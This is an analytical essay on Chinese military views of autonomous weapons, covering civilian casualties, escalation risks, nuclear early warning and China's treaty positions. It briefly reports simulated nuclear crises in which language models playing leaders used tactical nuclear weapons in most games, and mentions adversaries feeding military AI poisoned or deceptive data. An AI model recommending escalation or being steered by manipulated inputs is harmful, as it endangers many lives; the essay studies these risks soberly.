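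In 2010, the philosopher Bradley Strawser concluded that operators of remotely controlled drones are less tempted to break the rules and can take longer to look, because they cannot be shot. Renic and Schwarz accept that rage and hatred cause atrocities, but reply that defenders of these weapons overlook atrocities committed without such emotions.

Both sides are right about the atrocities they have in mind. But Strawser's operator is safer for civilians because of time and a clear view of the target, not a lack of feeling. An army can easily give up that advantage by putting an operator in charge of a large swarm, who can be as hurried as the sentry at the checkpoint and know less about who is in the car.

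The evidence gives little support to the fear that screens make operators numb. Distance does seem to make it somewhat easier to harm people, but many operators suffer from what they have done, and their suffering does not stop the strikes. There are much stronger grounds for concern about the organisation around the operator, specifically which results it rewards, how crudely its system sorts people into targets, and whether anyone has the time and practice to refuse. Wu and Qiao worried about the operator's state of mind, but an army that wanted to prevent wrongful killing would learn more by examining what it rewards its crews for doing.

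## What do they say will happen to civilians?

Chinese military writers give two reasons why intelligent weapons might kill more civilians. The more common one is that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants. The other is that the distinction is fading, because civilian devices, networks and technicians are becoming part of the fighting. Better cameras and software would reduce mistaken identity, but they cannot determine whether a shopkeeper who reports a tank on a phone app is still legally protected.

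### Three dilemmas for a machine

In their 2021 study, Zhang and Yang named three ethical dilemmas of lethal autonomous weapons. Metcalf translates them as "algorithmic differentiation", "military needs and collateral damage", and the responsibility gap.

Algorithmic differentiation means using software to work out whom a weapon may attack. In a war between regular armies, the software can use uniforms and the shapes of vehicles. A guerrilla may dress like a civilian, so the software has to distinguish fighters by what they are doing. A man digging beside a road at night could be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch. Even an enemy uniform does not settle whether someone may be attacked, because the law forbids attacking a badly wounded soldier.

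The dilemma of military needs and collateral damage is about proportionality, and it would remain even if a weapon could recognise everyone perfectly. Software can estimate how many people a bomb will kill in a given building. The military value of the attack is harder to estimate because it depends on the rest of the war. For example, destroying a bridge may be very valuable if enemy tanks are about to cross it, but have almost no value once they have crossed.

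A commander could instead give the machine a numerical limit on civilian deaths, and armies already use such numbers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that they proposed over 50 such strikes and that he approved them all. A machine could easily follow such a rule, but a fixed limit cannot replace the judgement that the law requires, because two deaths may be excessive in a strike on a parked lorry when ten are not in a strike on a headquarters. The Iraqi case also gives little reason to think that asking a person will lead to stricter decisions.

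The responsibility gap, which concerns who answers for mistakes, matters to civilians because a bereaved family may find nobody to accuse.

In their CNA survey, Pollpeter and Kerrigan found several authors who feared "indiscriminate killing" by autonomous systems. Some blamed the machines' inability to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Others stressed that machines feel no compassion, regret or guilt, and so might mistreat civilians, the wounded and prisoners. The first problem is more serious for civilians. A weapon that correctly identifies a farmer and follows its rules will leave him alone even though it feels no compassion. Compassion matters more for people a soldier may lawfully kill, such as an enemy asleep in his tent.

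### What 99 per cent accuracy means in a crowd

A recognition system can be very accurate and still mark far more civilians than fighters. Suppose a drone scans a town of 10,000 people, ten of whom are fighters, and its system is right 99 per cent of the time about both groups. It will mark about ten fighters. It will also mark 1 per cent of the other 9,990 people, or about 100 civilians, so about ten out of every eleven people it marks will be civilians.

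The general rule, with *a* for the system's accuracy and *p* for the share of fighters in the crowd, is:

share of marked people who are fighters = *ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*))

The numbers here and in the table are illustrative. In the table, the accuracy stays at 99 per cent and only the crowd changes.

| Fighters among 10,000 people | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Civilians as a share of those marked |
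|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |

Raising the accuracy to 99.9 per cent would still leave about ten civilians marked in the town with ten fighters. A second check, as accurate as the original one, would reduce the original 100 marked civilians to one, but only if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If both systems mistake a shovel for a rifle, the second check won't correct the error.

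A soldier who was right 99 per cent of the time would do just as badly in that town, but soldiers do not judge 10,000 strangers in an afternoon. They usually have some reason to look at a particular person, such as a shot from his window, so a larger share of the people they judge are fighters. The arithmetic is therefore a strong objection to a weapon that searches a whole town, but not to one that attacks warships on the open ocean. The Taiwan Strait falls somewhere in between because it is crowded with merchant ships and fishing boats.

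### The humanoid soldiers

PLA Daily published another warning about indiscriminate killing in July 2025, in an article on humanoid robots by Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang. They warned that "large-scale, normalised use could lead to indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths", as quoted by Dang in *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters*. They expected legal charges and moral condemnation to follow, and called for ethical and legal research. The newspaper did not give their affiliations. Yuan Yi may also have written the earlier warning, since an author of that name wrote an October 2019 PLA Daily article on the need for international rules, which Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite on indiscriminate killing.

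Yuan, Ma and Yue judged military humanoid robots by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. They wrote that military humanoids "clearly violate" this law. That is true, but every missile that steers itself towards a crewed ship violates it too, so the robots' human shape is not the reason. Asimov's law is also far stricter than the law of war, which allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers.

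Their practical advice is less strict than Asimov's laws. *China Warns of Rogue Robot Troops Unleashing Terminator-Style "Indiscriminate Killings"* (2025), a blog's copy of press coverage, quotes their demand that robots be able to "suspend and limit excessive use of force in a timely manner". A robot that limits excessive force may still use some force, so its designers would have to specify whom it may harm. Asimov's laws don't help with that, because they treat all human beings alike.

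"Indiscriminate" also has a narrower meaning in law than in most of these articles. An attack is indiscriminate if, for example, it is not aimed at a particular military target or uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at one. If a robot shoots at anything warm, a commander who sends it into a market breaks the rule against such attacks. If a robot that normally recognises civilians shoots one by mistake, the death may be just as avoidable, but the attack was not necessarily indiscriminate. Zhu Qichao and Wang Wenjia (2023) used the Chinese word *lansha* (滥杀) when they described public fears of autonomous weapons in the newspaper Global Times. The word means wanton killing and covers both cases.

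Mamak and Kowalczewska (2023) argue in *Military robots should not look like a humans* that making robots look human could endanger human lives and so defeat the purpose of sending robots, which is to reduce deaths. For example, soldiers could learn to shoot at human figures without hesitating, because the figures are usually machines, and sooner or later shoot a person.

Research on humanoid robots for military use has continued despite the warning, and it gained momentum in 2025 and 2026. A Reuters investigation by Baptista, which drew on more than 100 procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents, found that Chinese military institutions were testing humanoids against battlefield requirements. PLA Daily itself called on researchers to move the technology faster from laboratories to military training grounds.

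### When civilian devices become weapons

The argument that the line itself is fading appears in the May 2020 PLA Daily article that described "autonomy risk". Its authors, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei, wrote that in a society where everything is connected, civilian devices of all kinds might be converted into weapons. They added that AI develops through commercial and civilian use and consists more of software than of hardware, which makes it much harder to track and control. (Their article also covers other risks, including accidental war.)

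Events have proved them right, at least for drones. Soldiers in Ukraine have hung grenades from quadcopters sold to photographers. Ukrainian civilians can also report incoming missiles and drones with a phone app, ePPO, by pointing the phone at the object and pressing a button. In May 2025, Ruben Stewart likewise warned on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that new technology is changing who takes part in war as well as its tools and tactics.

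Xu and Yang's remark is about objects, and the law treats objects and people differently. A civilian object becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at that moment. A quadcopter plainly qualifies when it is carrying a grenade, but not when it is being used at a wedding. A mobile phone mast that carries both drone commands and calls to the ambulance service may also qualify, but under the rule of proportionality the attacker must then consider the patients who could no longer call an ambulance.

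The First Additional Protocol protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but does not define a direct part. In 2009 the Red Cross published guidance with three tests, all of which an act must meet to count as direct participation. The act must be likely to harm a side's military operations, kill or injure people, or destroy objects. The harm must follow directly, either in one causal step or through a coordinated operation that the act is part of. And the person must be acting to support one side against the other.

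Applied to intelligent weapons, the guidance gives roughly these answers:

| What the civilian does | Taking a direct part? |
|---|---|
| Writes image-recognition software that an army later buys | No |
| Repairs drones in a factory far from the front | No |
| Changes a drone's target settings during an attack | Yes |
| Sends a tank's position to a gun crew so that it can fire | Yes |
| Films a damaged street and posts the video online | No, unless it is meant to direct an attack |

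Not all states accept the guidance, and they disagree most about the words "for such time". On the Red Cross's reading, a villager who reports a tank on Monday and goes back to selling vegetables regains protection from attack, although the police may still arrest him. Some military lawyers object that he could do the same every day and be safe each time he returned to his stall. But under the guidance, members of an armed group whose continuous job is fighting may be attacked until they leave that job.

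This rule makes the recognition problem much worse. A camera can show that a woman is holding a phone, but whether she may be attacked depends on what she is sending, to whom and for what purpose. Under the Protocol, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. A weapon that applied this strictly would hardly ever attack anyone out of uniform, and an army that found this too restrictive would be tempted to let the weapon treat a phone near the front as proof that its holder may be attacked.

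### China's own industry and militia

Xu and Yang described the conversion of civilian devices as a danger, but China also plans to use civilian resources in war. *從 AI應用看中共 UAV發展* (陳 and 張, 2022), a Taiwanese study of AI in Chinese drones, links the drone programme to military-civil fusion. Under this strategy, the PLA gets technology from civilian companies and universities, and civilian products make use of military research.

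Fusion does not turn a whole industry into a target. An engineer at a company that sells navigation chips to both farmers and the PLA is a civilian who takes no direct part in hostilities, even while at work. But if the factory makes parts for attack drones, an enemy may lawfully bomb it, and would have to consider the engineer's presence only when judging whether the attack was proportionate. Western armies also depend on civilian companies. Ferries show the risk more clearly. The PLA has used civilian car ferries to carry military vehicles in exercises, and a ferry full of tanks would be a lawful target in a war over Taiwan. An autonomous missile that recognised such ferries by outline alone could not distinguish one carrying tanks from one carrying families.

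It is harder to say which members of the militia are civilians. Chinese law counts the militia as part of the armed forces, alongside the PLA and the paramilitary police, yet most of its members have ordinary jobs. Some crew fishing boats that assert China's claims in the South China Sea. The Red Cross treats reservists as civilians until an army calls them up. On the same reasoning, a militiaman who is simply catching fish is a civilian until his unit mobilises him to watch enemy ships and report their positions. His boat looks the same from above in both cases, and so does the boat of a neighbour who never joined. If an enemy's drones came to classify fishing boats as possible threats, much of the danger would fall on fishermen with no part in the war.

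### Were a third of the dead civilians?

Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote a Chinese article in which Chen and Li claim that civilians have made up a third of the people killed in US military drone strikes abroad in recent years. Independent counts mostly give a much lower share. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London and New America, a research institute in Washington, compiled their figures largely from news reports. The American government published its own figures for strikes outside its main war zones. Each share below is the low estimate of civilian deaths divided by the low estimate of all deaths, or the high estimate divided by the high.

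| Count | Total killed | Civilians killed | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau, Pakistan, 2004–2018 | 2,515–4,026 | 424–969 | 17–24% |
| Bureau, Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Afghanistan, to 2020 | 8,858–16,901 | 910–2,200 | 10–13% |
| New America, Pakistan, 2004–2018 | 2,366–3,702 | 245–303 | 8–10% |
| US government, outside main war zones, 2009–2015 | 2,436–2,697 | 64–116 | 3–4% |

Chen and Li's figure resembles a 2010 estimate by Peter Bergen and Katherine Tiedemann of New America, who put the civilian share in Pakistan since 2004 at about 32 per cent. The institute later revised that estimate downwards. Wherever Chen and Li got their number, it describes "recent years" poorly. And the CIA, not the US military, ran the campaign in Pakistan.

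The lower figures also have problems. Few reporters could reach the strike sites, and New America left more than 200 of the dead in Pakistan unclassified. Counting them as civilians would roughly double its civilian share of deaths. The Bureau's total for Afghanistan includes strikes by crewed aircraft. In 2012 The New York Times reported that American officials counted all men of military age in a strike zone as fighters unless intelligence later cleared them. The government denied this when it released its figures in 2016.

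That dispute also matters for intelligent weapons. If engineers train a recogniser on records that label every adult man near a target as a fighter, it will learn to do the same. It could then score 99 per cent in tests against those records, even if a weapon using it kills civilians whom the records would count as fighters.

American strikes are also a convenient subject, because PLA authors can describe dead civilians at length without criticising their own army. Accusing the United States is useful in diplomacy too. When Jiang Bin called for human control in March 2026, he was answering a question that mentioned American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran, and he condemned the use of AI to violate other countries' sovereignty. His objection was to attacks on other countries, and it did not address whether a machine can recognise a civilian.

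China has fought no recent war of its own, but other countries have used its weapons in combat. Human Rights Watch found that a drone strike by the United Arab Emirates killed eight civilians at a Libyan biscuit factory in November 2019. The drone, a Wing Loong II, and its missile were both made in China. An author who wanted to know how remote attacks kill civilians could learn as much from this strike as from those in Pakistan.

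### Could precise machines spare civilians?

The Chinese case for optimism is mostly about soldiers. Liang forecasts wars with very few casualties because machines would do the fighting, and the CNA survey describes a similar prospect for the same reason. In PLA Daily, on the same page as Xu and Yang's warning, Li Jiyong wrote that the emphasis in future war is on limited aims and precise control, in pursuit of "zero casualties", but argued that infantry would still have to bleed. These forecasts do not address the fear of indiscriminate killing, because an army can lose very few soldiers and still kill many civilians.

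Western defenders of autonomous weapons make a more direct argument. In *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, Horowitz (2016) adds to Arkin's point about emotion, arguing that machines do not get tired and should shoot more accurately, so they might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Horowitz also notes that armies are unlikely to buy weapons they cannot predict, because such weapons would fail in their missions. This is only partly reassuring, because an army has much less military reason to reject a missile that hits the enemy's radar and kills the people downstairs than one that misses the radar.

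The Israeli Harpy, Horowitz's own example, handles the first of Zhang and Yang's dilemmas fairly well but cannot address the second at all. It flies over an area until it detects a certain type of radar, then dives into it. It is good at recognising its target, since hospitals and buses do not emit the signals of an air-defence radar, but it will attack whether the radar is on a military base or on the roof of a school.

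Horowitz therefore judges autonomous weapons by type. A munition that a person launches at a known target raises few new problems, and autonomy may help it reach the right target. A drone that patrols in search of insurgents is much riskier, because it does more of the work of telling them from civilians. This fits the earlier crowd calculation, in which the weapon's accuracy mattered less than where it searched for targets.

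Accurate aim also does not correct a wrong identification. On 29 August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul destroyed the car they had chosen and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed the driver, an aid worker, for hours and apparently mistook his water containers for explosives. A good recognition system might have noticed the children near the car, but one that had learned from the same analysts might have repeated their mistake.

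More precise weapons can also lead an army to attack more often. Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes that kill two civilians each. If new weapons halve the deaths per strike, the same 100 strikes kill 100 civilians instead of 200. But if commanders then approve 300 strikes because each one now looks acceptable, 300 civilians die.

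## Could intelligent weapons start or widen a war?

Cheaper strikes can tempt commanders to make more of them, and some Chinese authors fear that governments will treat war itself the same way. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei include this fear in their May 2020 article in PLA Daily, which sorts the dangers of military AI under five headings:

- Competition: great powers adopt unreliable systems because none dares to fall behind.
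- Reliability: several sides' systems meet on one battlefield, disturb one another and fail, while enemies feed them poisoned data.
- Autonomy: human supervision weakens, decisions speed up and striking first becomes more tempting.
- Diversification: cheap unmanned weapons make war easier to choose, and an opponent may take one for an attack.
- Proliferation: the software spreads around the world and reaches terrorists.

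An army could deal with one of these dangers without reducing the others. For example, if an officer had to approve every shot, a faulty machine would do less damage, but an army of machines would still lose few soldiers, which would make war easier to choose.

### Wars that cost the attacker less

Xu and Yang argue that swarms are fairly cheap and that an army of machines suffers few casualties, which changes what a country stands to gain and lose from war. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found the same argument in their CNA survey. They also found authors who thought cheap robots might let weak countries "even the odds" against strong ones, and so make war more likely. Such robots could also make war less likely, because a weak country with thousands of drones is harder to invade. Pollpeter and Kerrigan note that these weapons could help others defend themselves against the PLA, and Taiwan would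 be the obvious case.

There is some evidence that governments treat low-risk wars differently. American law requires a president to end hostilities after about 60 days unless Congress approves them. When the bombing of Libya passed that limit in 2011, Barack Obama's administration argued that the law did not apply, partly because American forces were unlikely to suffer casualties. Most of the aircraft had pilots, and the argument was about continuing a war rather than starting one, but a government with an army of machines could make the same argument more often.

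The expectation of few casualties may also be wrong. Russia and Ukraine have used more drones than any armies before them, and their war has killed or wounded well over a million people. A government that started a war expecting machines to do the fighting could cause heavy casualties it did not foresee.

### An arms race as a prisoner's dilemma

Xu and Yang describe competition between great powers as a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives an example in which two countries each decide whether to deploy AI weapons they do not fully trust. The numbers are illustrative, and higher numbers are better.

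| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A deploys | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by deploying whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or deploys (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both deploy and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

The argument depends on assigning a value of 4 to being the only country with the weapons. Xu and Yang themselves doubt that these systems are robust or predictable. If fear of an accidental war lowered that value to 2.5, a country would prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, which is much easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because each side needs only reassurance that the other will hold back.

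Even in a true prisoner's dilemma, countries can restrain each other if the game is repeated for years. Suppose the numbers are yearly scores, and B will deploy permanently once it discovers that A has cheated. By cheating, A gains one point a year until B finds out and loses one point a year afterwards, so A benefits only if it can hide the cheating for long enough. Satellites can photograph a new missile silo but not a software update that lets a drone fire without permission, which is a good reason to expect an arms race in autonomy to be harder to stop than one in missiles. Huang Zhong (2020), a lecturer at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, went further in *智能武器：国际权力斗争的新动力* ("Intelligent Weapons: A New Driving Force in International Power Struggles") and called a new arms race unavoidable.

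### The reward for striking first

Xu and Yang imagine a fully automated battlefield where AI systems lock on to targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as war begins, and plan rapid, precise strikes. The other side has less time to react, so both sides have more reason to attack first. They consider this a great danger to strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power expects to gain by striking first.

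A simple calculation shows why a country might be tempted to attack first. Suppose it would suffer 20 units of damage if it attacked first, 60 if the enemy did, and none if neither attacked. If *p* is the chance that the enemy will attack, the country would suffer 60*p* units of damage on average by waiting and 20 for certain by attacking. Attacking therefore leads to less damage on average if *p* is more than one third. If faster weapons raise the damage from going second to 100, that threshold falls to one fifth. The enemy can do the same calculation, so the more one side suspects an attack, the more reason the other has to suspect one too.

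Shelters, decoys and spare headquarters have the opposite effect. If going second means a loss of only 25, the country should wait unless it is more than 80 per cent sure an attack is coming. Speed is therefore dangerous mainly when it increases the difference between the losses from going first and going second.

Other Chinese authors welcome the same advantage. Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote Chong Zhiqiang, who called the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of warfare, and Wang Ronghui, who praised autonomous weapons that can hide near their targets and wait in ambush. Li Shihua and two co-authors wrote on the PLA's news site, 81.cn (2021), that windows of advantage close almost as soon as they open, which is a reason to act at once. Yet neither Pollpeter and Kerrigan nor earlier CNA research found any discussion of how a first strike might escalate a war.

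Xu and Yang had discussed the danger of pre-emption during the period covered by Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey, in the newspaper that supplied most of the survey's articles. The survey does not cite their article, probably because Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched for "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization", and the article contains neither phrase. It uses "intelligentization risks" and "the application of AI in war" instead.

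The search terms are only part of the explanation, because authors who write about intelligent warfare usually explain how to win it. They take the war as given, and once a war has begun, surprise is an advantage. Xu and Yang wrote about risks, including what happens in a crisis when both sides know that surprise is an advantage. One newspaper can print both arguments because they rest on the same facts. The survey is still good evidence that authors who write about winning seldom consider escalation.

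Pollpeter and Kerrigan infer that the PLA may seek to strike first with autonomous weapons, partly because its official strategy of "active defence" can allow this. Their inference is plausible, but military writers in other countries also praise surprise, so PLA articles that do so are weak evidence of a plan on their own.

### When a drone looks like an attack

Xu and Yang also worry about unmanned submarines, aircraft and craft at the edge of space, and about software in computer networks. Since algorithms control them, an opponent may be unable to tell scouting from attacking and may treat a harmless mission as the start of a war. A crewed reconnaissance plane causes similar doubts, but its pilot can answer radio calls.

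Several drone incidents ended more calmly than this argument suggests. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Donald Trump approved air strikes but called them off, saying that killing perhaps 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, and the United States protested but did not retaliate.

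The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this pattern in war games with military officers and other security professionals, and published the results in 2022. Groups that lost a drone retaliated less than groups that lost a crewed aircraft in an otherwise similar crisis.

Whether an incident escalates seems to depend more on deaths than on whether the aircraft had a pilot. On 28 January 2024 a militia's drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and five days later the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The calmer incidents also involved single reconnaissance craft, which an opponent had time to identify. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones crossed into Poland. Poland called the incursion deliberate, while Russia denied targeting Poland. NATO aircraft shot some of the drones down, and the incident went no further. But a government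 would find it much harder to stay calm if twenty drones were heading for its missile bases during a crisis.

Drones may also make incidents more common, since governments take more risks with them and opponents are more willing to shoot them down. If incidents became five times as frequent and each was one fifth as likely to lead to war, the overall risk of war would not change.

### Machines that fail together

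Testing a weapon by itself cannot show how it will react to an enemy weapon that its designers have never seen. Xu and Yang therefore expect accidents to be more likely when several sides use such systems. Automated systems interacted in a similar way in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another's sales and the main American share index fell by almost 1,000 points within minutes before recovering most of the loss. An automatic five-second pause on a Chicago exchange helped to stop the fall, but two armies at war have no equivalent body that can impose a pause on them.

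Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, tested a military version in a 2020 study. Their players acted out a crisis in East Asia in which the United States, China and other countries had many autonomous systems. The systems' speed led to unintended escalation. Players also switched systems to more autonomous settings to show resolve, which made accidents more likely when the crisis was most dangerous. A single game can show how such an accident could happen, but not how often it would.

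### Terrorists and false blame

Xu and Yang compare the spread of AI weapons through computer networks to radioactive material scattered around the world. The comparison exaggerates the harm of each copy, because software can't hurt anyone without a drone, explosives and a target. But software spreads more easily than radioactive material because it costs almost nothing to copy.

Armed groups have already used simple drones. Pollpeter and Kerrigan describe a Chinese article on a thirteen-drone attack on Russian forces in Syria, in which the Russians took control of six drones electronically. That attack did not start a wider war, but an attack would be more dangerous if one government blamed it on another. Some Chinese analysts fear that terrorists or other third parties could set nuclear powers against each other through AI-assisted "smart intrusions" into computer networks, according to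 China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*.

### Could fear of the weapons keep the peace?

Some Chinese authors expect intelligent war to be so terrible that governments will restrain it. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite Fu Wanjuan and two co-authors in the newspaper, and Zhao and Zhang's ethics article, as comparing it with nuclear war. These Chinese authors argue that in a closely connected society the damage would spread so widely that states would act to limit it. Pollpeter and Kerrigan also cite Zhao and Zhang for the claim that cheap robots make war more likely. The two claims are compatible, because a war could look cheap at the start and become terrible later.

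The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak when applied to the first step into war. A leader considering a nuclear launch knows roughly how bad the result could be, but one who sends ten drones across a border can hope that nothing much will happen. Fear of an intelligent war might therefore help to end one, or keep it small, without preventing that first step.

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), two civilian scholars in Beijing, are optimistic for a different reason. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Impact of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance"), they describe AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules. They expect it to help great powers deter conventional attacks without upsetting the stability that nuclear weapons provide. Their prediction holds only if nuclear forces can still survive an attack, which many other Chinese specialists doubt.

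### The threat to nuclear forces

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) describes a 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University. In this account, AI can be dangerous simply by weakening confidence that a country could strike back, even if it does not destroy the country's nuclear forces. For instance, it could help the United States find mobile missile launchers in China and Russia. Leaders might then have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war. Chen and Zhu suggested stronger silos and deception, which would reduce this pressure. They also suggested attacking the enemy's sensors, which could look like the start of a first strike.

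Chinese authors disagree about whether drones could do much damage to China's nuclear forces. China Brief cites a 2021 article in the PLA's newspaper which warns that swarms might break through air defences and destroy China's means of nuclear retaliation. Sceptics reply that drones carrying ordinary explosives cannot destroy hardened silos, and that launchers in mountain caves and submarines in the open ocean are hard to find.

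In June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries near Russian air bases and hit nuclear-capable bombers. The attack supports the warning for aircraft parked in the open, but it did not target silos or submarines. Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces, but Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones. Most of its nuclear weapons were not on those bombers, so it had less reason to panic than a country whose whole force seemed at risk.

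A conventional war could also become nuclear by mistake. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes the "entanglement" of nuclear and conventional forces that share bases or command networks. If an enemy attacked a network to stop China's conventional missiles, China might believe that its nuclear missiles were the real target. Huang Zhong adds that a country losing an intelligent war could deliberately escalate, using tactical nuclear weapons to regain the initiative locally.

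Yuan finds that, despite these dangers, Chinese experts are generally confident that stability will hold, because nuclear powers can harden, hide and duplicate their forces. Yuan also reports that they have little trust in AI for nuclear command and insist on human intervention.

### AI in nuclear warning

China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. But the American defence department believes that China is building sensors that would allow it to launch on warning, meaning to fire back before the enemy's warheads explode. If the sensors gave a false alarm, China could break its promise by using nuclear weapons first while believing that it was retaliating. China is also enlarging the force it could launch on such a warning. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that China deployed new warheads in 2025.

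According to China Brief, Chinese experts fear that the volume of warning data could overwhelm commanders. They hope that AI will separate real warnings from false ones and so give commanders more time to decide. Saalman cites an academic at Dalian Maritime University who makes a similar case for using AI.

Others point out that AI could produce false warnings of its own. Nuclear attacks are so rare that engineers have few examples to train it on. An enemy could also learn which signs the system relies on, and hide or display them to mislead it. Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology add that a fast cyberattack might disable nuclear systems before anyone knew who was responsible, which could increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still worked.

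Some scholars also foresee AI suggesting responses to commanders. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on 21 simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the leaders. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons. Because the crises were fictional, the results are poor evidence of how often the models would recommend a real strike, but they are a strong argument against assuming that the models' advice will be cautious.

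### What "a human decides" leaves open

Xi and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, states broadly accept this principle but have not agreed on what it means. In *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, Su and Yuan (2023) translate a Chinese analysis that lists three uses of AI: analysing intelligence and assisting decisions, improving command systems, and making launchers more autonomous. AI could do all the work in the first two, and some in the third, while a person still gave the order to fire.

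That person would need to know how far to trust a warning. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in an ordinary year is one in 1,000, and the warning system always detects a real attack but gives one false alarm every ten years. Only about one alarm in 100 would then be real. If AI reduced false alarms to one a century, about one in eleven would be real, so a leader who believed every alarm would still usually be wrong. In a very dangerous year, with a one-in-ten chance of attack, about ten in eleven of the improved system's alarms would be real. The leader's judgement of the political situation therefore matters as much as the quality of the machine.

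In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to judge a satellite warning of five American missiles. He reported a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar had detected nothing. The satellite system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov was useful because he had a reason to doubt the warning and a separate source to check it against. If AI had combined the satellite and radar data into a single 95 per cent likelihood of attack, he would have had the same authority but much less information on which to base a decision.

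The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes automated "firebreaks" to block AI actions that lead towards nuclear war, and moving away from plans for immediate retaliation. A firebreak could stop a machine from escalating by itself, but it would not stop a leader who believed a false warning. Giving up immediate retaliation would help more against false warnings, because a leader who can safely wait an hour will find out whether the missiles were real.

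## What is China's official position, and do its weapons fit it?

The Chinese government promises human control of conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones. It has set out this position mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. A group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the convention since 2017.

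### From a treaty to a definition

In December 2016 China told the other members that it supported a legally binding protocol on the use of these weapons. Lawfare, an American website on law and security, noticed that this support was no longer in China's position paper by April 2018. China now asked only that states fully consider how general legal norms applied. It also reserved the term "lethal autonomous weapon" for machines with five traits, including that nobody can stop the machines and that they learn by themselves.

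Days later, on 13 April, its delegates called for a ban after all. According to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), they wanted a protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons but stressed that it should cover only the use of such weapons. The delegation confirmed to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) that it did not support a ban on developing or producing them. Also on 13 April, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

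A state can develop weapons that it has promised not to use, so this was less of a contradiction than it seems. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their manufacture, and several great powers kept large stocks for decades. Those stocks made the promise easy to break, and an army with tested software for autonomous attack could also easily break a promise not to use it.

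In December 2021 China submitted a paper on military AI in general. Its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called it China's first proposal to regulate military AI (Xinhua, 2021). The paper covers research, deployment and use, and in it China wrote that humans must bear the ultimate liability. Li also said that China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. These principles do not specify which weapons China wanted to forbid.

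### Five traits at once

The most exact statement of the position is China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It lists almost the same five traits that China used in 2018, which an online essay, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, quotes in full. In 2018 the traits defined lethal autonomous weapons as a whole, so a machine that lacked one of them was outside the experts' remit. In 2022 they defined only the "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which China said states should ban, while regulating the rest as "acceptable".

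| Trait | China's explanation | A weapon that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, and the means, to kill | A drone that finds soldiers by itself and sends their position to a gun crew |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | A missile whose operator can change its route halfway |
| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop it once it has started | A swarm with a recall signal, even if nobody has time to send it |
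| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | A drone that attacks only what it takes for a tank |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | Any weapon whose software stays the same after take-off |

China would ban a weapon only if it had all five traits. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, observed that China treats them as a package, unlike some other governments that proposed to ban certain autonomous weapons and regulate others. The ban would cover only one of the 32 possible combinations of having or lacking each trait. China described its list as open, but adding a sixth required trait would narrow the ban further.

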